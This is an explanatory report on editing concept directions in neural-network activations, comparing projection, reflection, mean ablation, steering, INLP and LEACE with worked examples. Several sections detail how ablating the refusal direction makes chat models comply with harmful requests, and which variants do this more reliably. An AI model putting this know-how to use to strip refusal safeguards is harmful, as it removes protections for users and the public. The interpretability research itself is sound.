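# Removing versus inverting a concept direction in a neural network, and the risk of overshooting

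## Concept directions and four ways to edit them

Activation editing, or activation steering, is a family of techniques that change how a trained neural network behaves by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Researchers find a pattern in those numbers that goes with some concept, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or sounding nervous, then strengthen or weaken it. They have done this with language models and image generators.

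"Weaker" is ambiguous, though. An editor can delete the pattern, reset it to an ordinary level, reverse it or subtract a fixed amount of it. People often describe all four operations as removing a concept, but they give different results. The differences matter most when an edit overshoots. Someone trying to remove a model's nervousness might conceivably make it reckless. Part of that problem is arithmetic, and the rest depends on how the network processes the altered numbers, which researchers understand much less well.

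### Activations and concept directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. A transformer, the usual design, represents each token as a list of numbers that is updated at every layer. The list starts as a set of stored values for that token. At each layer, the attention component adds information from earlier tokens, and a second component processes each token separately and adds the result. The running total at a given layer is the token's activation, written h below. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, so changing an activation can change the text the model produces.

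An activation is also a point in space. BERT-base, a small early language model, has 768 numbers in each activation, so its activations are points in a 768-dimensional space. The working assumption behind activation editing, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation lies along the direction for refusal, the more strongly the network represents refusal. There are known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*).

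A concept direction v is a vector of length one. The component of h along v, written h·v, measures how far h extends in that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding up the products.

The most common way to find v is to take the difference in means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction. They kept the candidate that did best on a smaller held-out set, where removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and other behaviour had to stay much the same. The procedure worked on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.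 They note that the vector's direction shows which way the two averages differ, and its length shows how far apart they are. Dividing the vector by its length gives v, but the length is worth keeping because it is a natural unit for the size of an edit.

Researchers can also find a concept direction by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a vector. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains a logistic regression on a network's activations and uses its weight vector as the direction to delete. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other methods. One uses the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the other collects many such differences and takes their first principal component, the line along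 which they vary most.

Different methods of finding a concept direction can give different directions because they select for different properties. A probe finds the direction that best separates the two groups, but that direction may have little influence on what the network does next. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) compared several directions for refusal and found that the one that discriminated best was the worst one to delete.

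### Why researchers edit activations

The obvious reason to edit a concept direction is to control how a model behaves. Deleting the refusal direction made the models Arditi and colleagues tested comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them decline harmless ones, including a request for three health benefits of yoga. Developers would like to use the same method to reduce traits they do not want. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes "persona vectors" for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up, which researchers have used both to monitor a model during further training and to limit how much of the trait it picks up.

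Editing can also test whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read from one of its layers, since the information may be present but unused. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used sentences like "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", where the correct verb is "is" because the blank lies outside the clause about the officers. They edited BERT's activation at the blank to falsely encode that the blank was inside the clause. If BERT relies on that information, the edit should push it towards "are". A probe could read the clause boundary from every layer, but the edit shifted the verb in the way English grammar predicts only in the middle layers.

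### The edits as formulas

Any activation h is the sum of a part along v and a remainder orthogonal to v. The edits in this section change only the component along v, c = h·v.

Projection sets that number to zero:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Reflection reverses its sign. Geometrically it sends h to its mirror image on the other side of the plane through zero at right angles to v, and mathematicians call it a Householder reflection:

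h' = h − 2(h·v)v

Both are cases of one formula, which Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write with an adjustable strength β:

h' = h − β(h·v)v

The new component is (1 − β)c. When β is between 0 and 1, the concept gets weaker. At β = 1 the component is gone, at β = 2 it has its original size but the opposite sign, and above 2 it has the opposite sign and is larger than it was originally. A negative β amplifies the component. Glass and colleagues note that this kind of amplification only scales what is already there, so it cannot add a concept that the activation lacks.

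Negative steering follows a different rule. It subtracts the same amount α of the direction from every activation, whatever the activation contained:

h' = h − αv

Here the new component is c − α. An activation with a large component and one with none at all move equally far.

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) chose the proportional rule for *CASteer*, a method for keeping unwanted content out of generated images, because no single α suits all prompts and image patches. The prompts "an angry man" and "a furious man", for example, contain different amounts of anger, and so do different patches of one image. The effect of a fixed α also depends on the scale of the activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) adds or subtracts a direction for using a tool at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, but needs proportionally larger strengths in one setting where the activations are much longer on average.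 β has no units, so it avoids this dependence on scale.

Projection gives every activation the same component along v, so it permanently erases the information along v about which inputs had more of the concept. Reflection and negative steering keep that information, and both can be undone by reflecting again or adding α back. A new probe could separate the two groups after either of these edits as well as before.

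The edits also differ in how they affect an activation's length. The proportional formula changes the squared length by −β(2 − β)c², so projection shortens the activation, reflection leaves its length unchanged, and any β above 2 lengthens it. CASteer cites preservation of length as the reason for choosing β = 2.

Projection and reflection are linear, so a developer can build them into the weight matrices that write to the activations and release the model with the edit included. Glass and colleagues point out that these matrices cannot absorb a constant offset, because the offset does not depend on the activation.

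Reflection as an edit goes back at least to the BERT study by Ravfogel and colleagues, who described it as taking a mirror image. They used eight directions, each with its own classifier, and flipped a component only where it lay on the wrong side of the classifier's dividing plane. They then multiplied the result by four, which for a flipped component is the same as β = 5. They wanted an unmistakable counterfactual and did not aim for a normal value.

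### Ablation to zero and ablation to a mean

"Directional ablation", "projecting out", "projection steering" and "zeroing out" are all names for the β = 1 formula. Some researchers also call it concept erasure, although deleting one direction usually can't guarantee erasure in the strict sense.

In the wider study of network internals, ablation means replacing a quantity with a fixed value, which need not be zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is an arbitrary value for the network and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. The popular alternative is the quantity's mean over a set of reference inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across those inputs and keeps what they have in common.

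Applied to a concept direction, ablation to a mean is projection with a constant added back, where m is the chosen mean component:

h' = h − (h·v)v + mv

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argued for this version in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Projection to zero assumes that a behaviour is absent at the origin of activation space. They considered this assumption unjustified, since typical activations often lie far from the origin and the typical level of most behaviours in a network "is not 'none'". Their edit takes m from inputs that lack the behaviour. This report calls m the neutral value, meaning the component that the network has on ordinary inputs without the trait.

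Dang and Ngo measured the component of ordinary requests along the refusal direction at the last layer of eight chat models. In some models this component is tiny, so zero is a fair substitute for its usual value. In others it is large, and in one it is clearly negative.

Resetting to the mean over trait-free inputs has a different effect from resetting to the mean over all inputs. The erasure method LEACE, in its simplest case, resets to the mean over all inputs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes three edits when testing individual features of a network: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its mean on the task, and adding or subtracting a fixed-size step.

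### A worked example on a line

The edits change only the component along v, so they can be compared on a number line. Suppose this component averages 2 for inputs without a trait and 6 for inputs with it, and that the two groups are the same size. The overall mean is then 4. The neutral value is 2. The gap between the group averages is 4, which is also the length of the difference-in-means vector.

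| Edit | An input at 6 goes to | An input at 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (β = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to the trait-free mean | 2 | 2 |
| Reset to the overall mean | 4 | 4 |
| Reflection through zero (β = 2) | −6 | −2 |
| Reflection about the overall mean | 2 | 6 |
| Subtracting 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Subtracting 8 | −2 | −6 |

Projection overshoots in this example, even though it seems like the cautious option. It sets the value along the concept direction to zero, which matches the neutral value only if that is also zero, and here it is 2. An input with the trait moves by 6, when a move of 4 would have made it look ordinary. An input without the trait drops by 2, when it should not have changed.

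If the neutral value is negative, projection errs in the opposite direction. Suppose inputs without the trait sit at −3 and inputs with it sit at 1. Projection would move both groups to 0, taking the inputs with the trait only a quarter of the way to neutral and moving the others towards the trait it was supposed to remove. This applies to the model in which Dang and Ngo found a negative component on ordinary requests.

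Reflection about the overall mean correctly moves an input at 6 to 2, but it also moves an input at 2 to 6. It swaps the two groups, so it gives the trait to inputs that never had it. Gaintseva and colleagues observed this in the image model SDXL when they used a reflection about the mean, adjusted for how the activations vary, to turn horses into motorcycles. The edit worked, but it also produced a horse when the prompt asked for a motorcycle. They then derived one-directional switching as an alternative. Reflection through zero does not swap the groups in the example, because both start on the positive side. It moves both past the neutral value, and the inputs that had the trait end up furthest from it.

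The natural amount to subtract is 4, the gap between the groups, which moves an average input with the trait to neutral. But it also moves an ordinary input to −2, as far below neutral as the trait group was above it. Subtracting 8 makes average inputs from both groups overshoot neutral.

No choice of α or β gets both groups right. For example, taking 6 to 2 requires β = 2/3, which also moves an ordinary input from 2 to about 0.7. Of the edits in the table, only the reset to the trait-free mean puts both groups where ordinary inputs belong. However, it requires deciding which inputs count as ordinary. It also erases harmless variation, because real inputs scatter around their averages and the reset would move trait-free inputs at 1 and at 3 to 2.

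### Two senses of overshoot

An edit overshoots in activations when it moves the component past the neutral value to the other side, as projection, reflection through zero and the larger subtraction did in the table. Overshoot in behaviour means that the model shows the opposite of the trait, for example when a model edited to be less cautious takes risks that an ordinary model would avoid.

In an older engineering sense, "overshoot" means going past a target before settling. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a network as steps in time and tracks the gap between the edited activations and their target. When the correction built up from layer to layer, the gap closed, went well past zero and then settled. This is also overshoot in activations, but measured across the network's layers.

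Overshoot in activations does not necessarily cause overshoot in behaviour. One reason is that researchers found the direction by comparing inputs with a trait to inputs without it, which doesn't establish what happens when an edit pushes the activation past the values for inputs without the trait. An activation at −6 may be unlike anything that occurred in training.

When a concept has no opposite, fully reversing its direction in activation space can work as plain removal. CASteer uses reflection (β = 2) throughout its main experiments, which include erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy and erasing nudity. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model and 12 after reflection, while a common measure of image quality improved slightly. These results provide little evidence about traits that do have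 an opposite.

How behaviour changes with steering strength also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether they would say various statements, many of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic character. They varied both the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt. They modelled steering as shifting the log-odds that the network assigns to the persona by the same amount for every input. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results.

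The curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Lowering the log-odds from 0 to −4 cuts the probability from 50% to about 2%. Lowering them by another 4 cuts it to about 0.03%, a difference nobody would notice in conversation. On this account, a large overshoot in activations can leave the model behaving as if the trait were simply absent. But this result is partly built into the account, because it compares the persona with everything that is not the persona. A yes-or-no question also cannot distinguish a model that has stopped sounding like a psychopath from one that has become unusually kind.

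An edit can also go too far and break the model's output instead of removing or reversing the trait. When Marshall and colleagues projected out the refusal direction in an RWKV recurrent language model, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. Resetting to the trait-free mean instead gave fluent text. Based on the activations, they judged that projection was too strong an intervention for this model.

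Behaviour can change even when the edited component barely does. Glass and colleagues built refusal ablation into the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. When they trained the models further on ordinary instruction data, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. Across their experiments, further training had reversed only about 0.4% of the edit on average, so the models were refusing by some other means. The component along v is only one of several influences on the behaviour, so measuring it cannot replace testing what the model does.

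## Removing a direction, and what counts as neutral

Removing a concept requires deciding what value of the component along v counts as the concept's absence. The main candidates are zero, which leaves nothing along v; the mean over all inputs, which is typical neither of inputs with the trait nor of those without it; and the mean over inputs that lack the trait, which matches ordinary inputs.

The right neutral value depends on the concept. For refusal, the mean over inputs without the trait is sensible, because a model that isn't refusing simply answers. For truth, the inputs without the trait are false statements, so resetting to their mean would make everything look false. The neutral value there is the midpoint between the true and false means. For nervousness, it is the mean of the ordinary text if researchers found the direction by comparing nervous text with ordinary text, and the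 midpoint if they compared nervous text with confident text.

Most evidence on zero and the mean as neutral values comes from ablating whole parts of a network, such as attention heads, which work in parallel inside an attention component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, removes a head's average output. Later layers may need that average even though it carries no information about the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because more of the network had to stay intact to maintain performance.

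Zero is sometimes a better replacement value than the mean. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting parts of an image classifier to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This may be because units in such classifiers often output exactly zero when they detect nothing, so later layers often receive zero anyway. Other replacement values are also meant to disrupt the model as little as possible. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tries a neuron's most common value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses whichever constant harms the model least.

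Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. A unit's dose is +1 at its normal value, −1 at the value it would take for the other statement, and 0 halfway between. In the number-line example, projecting an input from 6 to 0 is a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the average trait-free input. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 over a balanced set, but it gives large doses to pairs whose two values are close, up to 5.1 in their data.

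They also show that if later layers respond linearly, resetting a unit to any fixed value can erase the difference between two classes or shift both together, but cannot swap them.

### The 2024 refusal study

Arditi and colleagues used zero as the neutral value in chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. In Llama 3 8B, projecting out the refusal direction reduced the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction increased refusals.

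Projection had little effect on most general benchmarks. Average losses were below 1%, and most were indistinguishable from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss. When they asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited model rejected the premise. The edited model suggested reasons for the secrecy, such as national security and fear of panic. The edit may have weakened a broader tendency to push back on the user, which includes refusal.

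These results don't establish that zero is neutral in general, because the researchers kept only directions they could delete without much changing other behaviour. That selection favours directions along which ordinary inputs already lie close to zero. Even for these directions, projection made every model slightly worse at predicting its own earlier answers to harmless instructions.

### The affine objection

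Marshall and colleagues based their objection to zero on an ambiguity in the term "linear representation". A strictly linear function must be zero at the origin, but an affine function can have a constant term that makes it nonzero there. If refusal is an affine function of the activation, its level only makes sense relative to a reference point, and projection to zero sets it to an arbitrary level. If the neutral value is far from zero, the projection also moves the activation to a region where the model seldom operates.

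Their full formula takes the reset to the trait-free mean and adds back a chosen amount of the trait:

h' = h − (h·v)v + mv + tgv

Here g is the gap between the two group averages and t is the desired level of the trait. At t = 0 the component equals the trait-free average, and at t = 1 it equals the average with the trait. Matching these two averages fixes m and g, so only t is left to choose.

They tested the formula on ten models, aiming to make t, rather than the prompt, determine whether the model refused. Llama 3 8B answered both a harmful request and a question about changing careers at t = 0, and refused both at t = 1. Simply adding multiples of the difference vector controlled refusal less well because it preserved the original gap between the two prompts.

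The trait-free mean was not perfectly neutral, however. Llama 3 8B responded most similarly to harmful and harmless prompts at t = −0.5 and t = 1.5. Making it treat both alike therefore meant moving half a gap past the trait-free mean, a deliberate overshoot in activations. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the reset may leave some information behind. In preliminary tests, LEACE didn't help and often made control worse.

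Their most striking evidence against treating zero as neutral also comes from a single model, the RWKV network that produced gibberish under projection. They found that projection was not too strong an edit for Llama 2. The objection is geometrically sound, but these experiments don't show how often it matters.

### When projection does too little or too much

Dang and Ngo answered that question for the activation after the last layer. From there, the model only rescales the activation to a standard length and applies a fixed linear map, which gives every possible next token a score. The effect of the edit can therefore be written down exactly. Apart from a positive factor that doesn't affect which token ranks first,

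new scores = old scores − β√d · cos(h, v) · f

where d is the number of entries in the activation and f is a fixed list with one number per token. The list f determines which tokens the edit suppresses or promotes. The cosine of the angle between h and v determines how strongly. This formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited models' answers on 96.1% of prompts.

The formula measures the angle from zero, but last-layer activations cluster far from zero, around a shared direction. If v points partly along that direction, even ordinary inputs have a sizeable cosine with v, so the edit changes ordinary text. The edit also works less well on its targets, because less of v's fixed length is left for the part that separates the two groups.

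The table gives Dang and Ngo's figures for four of their eight models. The arrows run from plain projection to Centered Ablation, their correction.

| Model | Mean cosine, ordinary requests | Mean cosine, harmful requests | Harmful requests answered fluently | Outputs that collapsed | Harmless answers substantially rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.02 | 0.53 | 52% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 35% → 34% |
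| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.21 | 0.43 | 34% → 63% | 0% → 0% | 46% → 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.28 | 0.32 | 10% → 57% | 0% → 0% | 44% → 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 14% → 14% | 50% → 1% | 73% → 33% |

The sign of the cosine on ordinary requests matches the type of failure. In the two Llama models the cosine is negative, so projection to zero stops short of neutral. In Llama-3.2-3B, projection moves the average harmful request by 0.32, but the gap between harmful and ordinary requests is 0.60, and 86% of the answers still open with a refusal. In Gemma-2-9B the cosine is positive and large, so projection overshoots. It moves the average harmful request by 0.68, when 0.24 would reach neutral, and half of the outputs degenerate into repetition. In Qwen2.5-7B zero is already nearly neutral, so the correction makes little difference.

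Centered Ablation changes the direction instead of the value that the component is reset to. If u is the unit vector along the average ordinary activation, the corrected direction is

v − (v·u)u, rescaled to length one.

Ordinary inputs average zero along this new direction, so zero becomes the neutral value, and plain projection reaches it on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the mean cosine with the new direction became 0.00 for ordinary requests and 0.58 for harmful ones.

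The affine correction, applied at the same site, also centres ordinary inputs, and it was sometimes the stronger edit. It keeps all of v, so it moves harmful inputs further than Centered Ablation does, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ω²), where ω is the overlap between v and u. For Gemma-2-9B the predicted factor is 1.13. But ordinary inputs also vary along the shared direction, and the affine correction erases part of that harmless variation. In the two Llama models and Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmless answers it rewrote was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with Centered Ablation. A judge model rated most rewritten answers as no worse than the originals, but on Gemma-2-9B it rated the original better in 28% of comparisons and the affine version better in 4.5%.

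The mean of harmful and harmless inputs together worked badly as a reference point. When Dang and Ngo centred the direction on it, they removed most of what separated the two groups. In simulations on a Qwen and a Llama model, the edit then flipped at most 7% of first tokens.

Collapse seems to have a threshold. It occurred when the edit shifted the token scores by more than their normal spread. Only plain projection on Gemma-2-9B exceeded this threshold, and it did so in all six runs. In the other 138 combinations of model, direction and calibration data, at most 4.2% of outputs collapsed. The threshold's exact position is uncertain because only one model exceeded it.

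Centring did not make every trait removable. Dang and Ngo also tried to remove happiness, sadness, anger and fear from short stories. At β = 1, the edits changed the rate at which a judge model detected the emotion by only 2.9 percentage points on average. At β = 3, which reverses the component and doubles its size, Centered Ablation removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. The anger direction mostly affected the punctuation of shouted dialogue, and removing it moved the anger into the narration. Refusal depends on a few tokens at the start of an answer, whereas emotional tone is spread through a text. Nervousness is probably more like emotional tone.

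Their measurements also show that an evaluation can easily miss the effects of an edit. No edit changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than 0.7 points, yet projection on Gemma-2-2B substantially rewrote 88% of harmless free-form answers. The small losses that Arditi and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests are therefore weak evidence that little else changed. Safety classifiers can also mislead, since one rated 1.7% of the collapsed outputs from Gemma-2-9B as harmful and another rated 98.3% as harmful.

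### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also partly offset an edit made in the middle of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score of the correct next token fell. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this recovery, across several model families and sizes. The recovery was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct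 token scored higher after the replacement than before.

Possibly 30% of the recovery came from the step that rescales activations to a standard length. Ablating a head usually shortens the activation, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, this happened every time with zero ablation, 98.75% of the time with mean ablation and 90.66% of the time when the head's output was replaced with unrelated output. Projection also shortens the activation, so rescaling should have the same effect, although Rushing and Nanda did not test concept directions.

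Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the intervention. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried just over half of each model's preference for the correct answer, while some later units pushed against it. As the researchers weakened the signal from the main neurons, this opposition also weakened, and eventually the same units supported the original answer. Of 81 later units, 52 opposed the signal in this way, 16 reinforced it and 13 had no reliable response. The responses were nearly linear as the dose went from +1 to −1 and levelled off beyond that.

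If concept directions have similar counterweights, pushing a component past neutral would meet growing resistance, at least up to a point. An overshoot in activations would then produce a smaller overshoot in behaviour. This is speculative. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights might explain why refusal partly recovers after projection, but they did not test this.

Arditi and colleagues ruled out one form of compensation by projecting out the refusal direction at every layer, so that no later component could write it back. A model can still decline by other means. After Centered Ablation, Gemma-2-9B stopped opening its answers with a refusal, but 116 of 240 answers still deflected the request, for example by explaining that it was harmful. Dang and Ngo found a separate direction that distinguished these deflections from compliance. Deleting only that direction had almost no effect,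 and switching between the two directions worked no better than Centered Ablation alone.

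## How INLP and LEACE erase a concept

Researchers who work on concept erasure look for a small edit to a network's activations that leaves no linear classifier able to detect the concept. They set this goal first and then find an edit that meets it, whereas someone who projects, reflects or subtracts picks a direction first and then sees what the edit does. Much of the work on concept erasure has been about fairness. For example, a company that screens job applications might want a language model's activations to carry no information about gender. The two best-known methods are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from 2023.

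### What linear erasure requires

A linear classifier, such as a linear probe, scores an activation with a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. An edit achieves linear erasure if no linear classifier, even one trained on the edited activations, predicts the concept better than the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. If 30% of inputs have the concept, that guess might be a probability of 30% for every input.

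INLP and LEACE both aim to stop linear classifiers from beating a constant guess, but they define "beating" differently. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, defines it by accuracy. No linear classifier should be right more often than always guessing the more common class. LEACE defines it by loss, the penalty that a classifier minimises in training. No linear classifier may have a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the logistic loss used to train many probes are both convex.

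The definition based on loss has an exact test, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, restate. An edit achieves linear erasure if and only if every entry of the edited activation has zero covariance with the concept label z:

Cov(h', z) = 0

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If z is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the rest,

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)δ

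where p is the share of inputs with the concept and δ is the difference in means, before anyone divides it by its length to get v. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two groups have the same average activation.

Equal average activations are enough because they give any linear score the same average, c, in both groups. Since the loss is convex, replacing each input's score with its group's average cannot raise the average loss. This replacement gives every input the score c, so for any linear classifier, some constant guess does at least as well.

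Equal averages are also necessary. If the averages differ, a score along δ has a different average in each group. A regression line that predicts the label from that score then has a nonzero slope and a lower squared error than any constant prediction.

Passing LEACE's test does not guarantee that a classifier's accuracy falls to the baseline. Suppose four inputs with a concept have components of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four without it have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the concept passes the test. But a classifier that labels anything above zero as having the concept is right 75% of the time. A few outliers can pull a group's average away from where most of the group lies. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness.

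The theorem also does not specify where the two averages should meet, so linear erasure cannot determine which value is neutral. In the earlier number-line example, the groups with and without a trait averaged 6 and 2. Sending every input to the same value erases the trait equally well whether that value is 0, 2, 4 or −100.

### INLP, mean projection and RLACE

INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. It then projects every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose weighted sum under the classifier's weights is zero. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the β = 1 projection, where v is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length one. The classifier now gives every input the same score, so it can no longer predict the concept. INLP trains a new classifier on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until a new classifier does no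 better than guessing the majority class.

One round of INLP is usually not enough, because the weight vector w that best predicts a concept seldom points along δ, the difference between the group averages. Training also steers w away from directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons. If w has length one, projecting it out changes the difference from δ to δ − (δ·w)w. Unless w and δ are parallel, some of the difference remains, and the next classifier can use it.

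Each new classifier's weights are orthogonal to the previous ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection that deletes all the directions found. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, using 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier initially separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. The study of relative clauses in BERT also used INLP to find the eight directions it reflected.

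Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection, which projects along δ without training a classifier and makes the group averages equal in one step. On the GloVe gender task it needed one projection, where INLP typically needs 10 to 15. Their explanation is that the direction found by the support vector machines often used for INLP depends on the inputs near the boundary between the groups, while the averages depend on every input. To deal with outliers, they also proposed projecting along the difference between two multidimensional medians, but these take a lot of computation for long vectors.

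By this standard, projecting out a difference in means erases a concept linearly, at least on the inputs, layer and token position used to compute the means. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues removed met the standard there. They then removed the same direction at every layer and position, but the difference in means may point in a different direction at the others, so linear erasure isn't guaranteed there. Projecting out a direction taken from a probe usually fails the standard even on the activations used to train the probe.

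Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) searches directly for the best projection. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) sets up the search as a game between a classifier and a projection. The algorithm alternates between small steps that adjust the classifier to lower its loss and small steps that adjust the projection to raise that loss. The researchers fix in advance how many dimensions the projection may delete. Projections are hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the algorithm also searches over all such averages, which is the "relaxed" part of the name.

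If the predictor is a least-squares regression, deleting the direction of the covariance between the activations and the label is enough to make it useless. INLP's first round instead deletes the regression's weight vector, which generally points in a different direction, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary.

### LEACE

LEACE looks for the edit that changes the activations least. It considers every edit of the form h' = Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Among those that bring the covariance with the label to zero, it picks the one with the smallest average squared change, E[‖h' − h‖²]. The solution is a formula, so nobody has to train a classifier:

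A = I − W⁺(WΣxz)(WΣxz)⁺W

b = E[h] − A·E[h]

The symbols mean the following:

- I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
- E[h] is the average activation over the data used to fit the edit.
- Σxz is the covariance between activations and labels. The x in the subscript stands for the activation. For a yes-or-no concept, Σxz is a vector that points along δ.
- W is the whitening matrix, (Σxx^½)⁺, where Σxx holds the variances and covariances of the activation's own entries. Multiplying centred activations by W gives them a variance of 1 in every direction in which they vary, and removes the correlations between entries.
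- The superscript ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which reverses a matrix as far as possible. W⁺ turns whitened activations back into ordinary ones. For a vector u, the product uu⁺ is the projection onto the line through u.

LEACE subtracts the average activation, whitens the result and finds its component along the whitened covariance direction. It then reverses the whitening on that component and subtracts it from the original activation. The vector b keeps the average activation unchanged.

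For a yes-or-no concept, if Σxx has an ordinary inverse, the formula simplifies to

h' = h − [r·(h − E[h]) / (r·δ)]δ, where r = Σxx⁻¹δ

The vector r points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares classifier. LEACE uses this classifier to measure how much of the concept an activation appears to contain, then moves the activation along the difference in means, δ. Mean projection uses δ for both steps, and a round of INLP uses its classifier's weights for both.

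Gaintseva and colleagues proved that projecting out the difference in means is the same as LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction. Real activations seldom meet these conditions. The researchers also derived a version of LEACE that doubles the subtracted term, which reverses the covariance between the activations and the concept instead of removing it.

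### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has two entries, x1 and x2, which both average zero. The variance of x1 is 2, the variance of x2 is 1 and the covariance between them is 1, so

Σxx = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Half the inputs have the concept and are labeled +1, and the rest are labeled −1. The covariance between the activations and the label is Σxz = (0.5, 0). With these labels and equal groups, the covariance is half the difference in means, δ, so δ = (1, 0). The groups differ on average in x1 but not in x2.

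We can get these numbers by letting x1 = x2 + e, where e has variance 1 and no correlation with x2. The covariance of e with the label is then 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. All the linear information about the concept is in e, while x2 adds unrelated variation to both entries.

For LEACE, the whitening matrix is W = [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]/√5, which gives WΣxz = (1, −0.5)/√5. The projection onto that vector is [[0.8, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.2]]. Multiplying by W on the right and W⁺ = [[3, 1], [1, 2]]/√5 on the left gives [[1, −1], [0, 0]], so

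A = [[0, 1], [0, 1]] and b = (0, 0)

LEACE therefore sends (x1, x2) to (x2, x2). Both new entries equal x2, which has zero covariance with the label. The edit subtracts x1 − x2, which is e, from the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, so the average squared change is 2 − 2×1 + 1 = 1.

Orthogonal projection along the mean difference also erases the concept, by sending (x1, x2) to (0, x2). But it deletes all of x1, including the part predictable from x2, so its average squared change is the variance of x1, which is 2.

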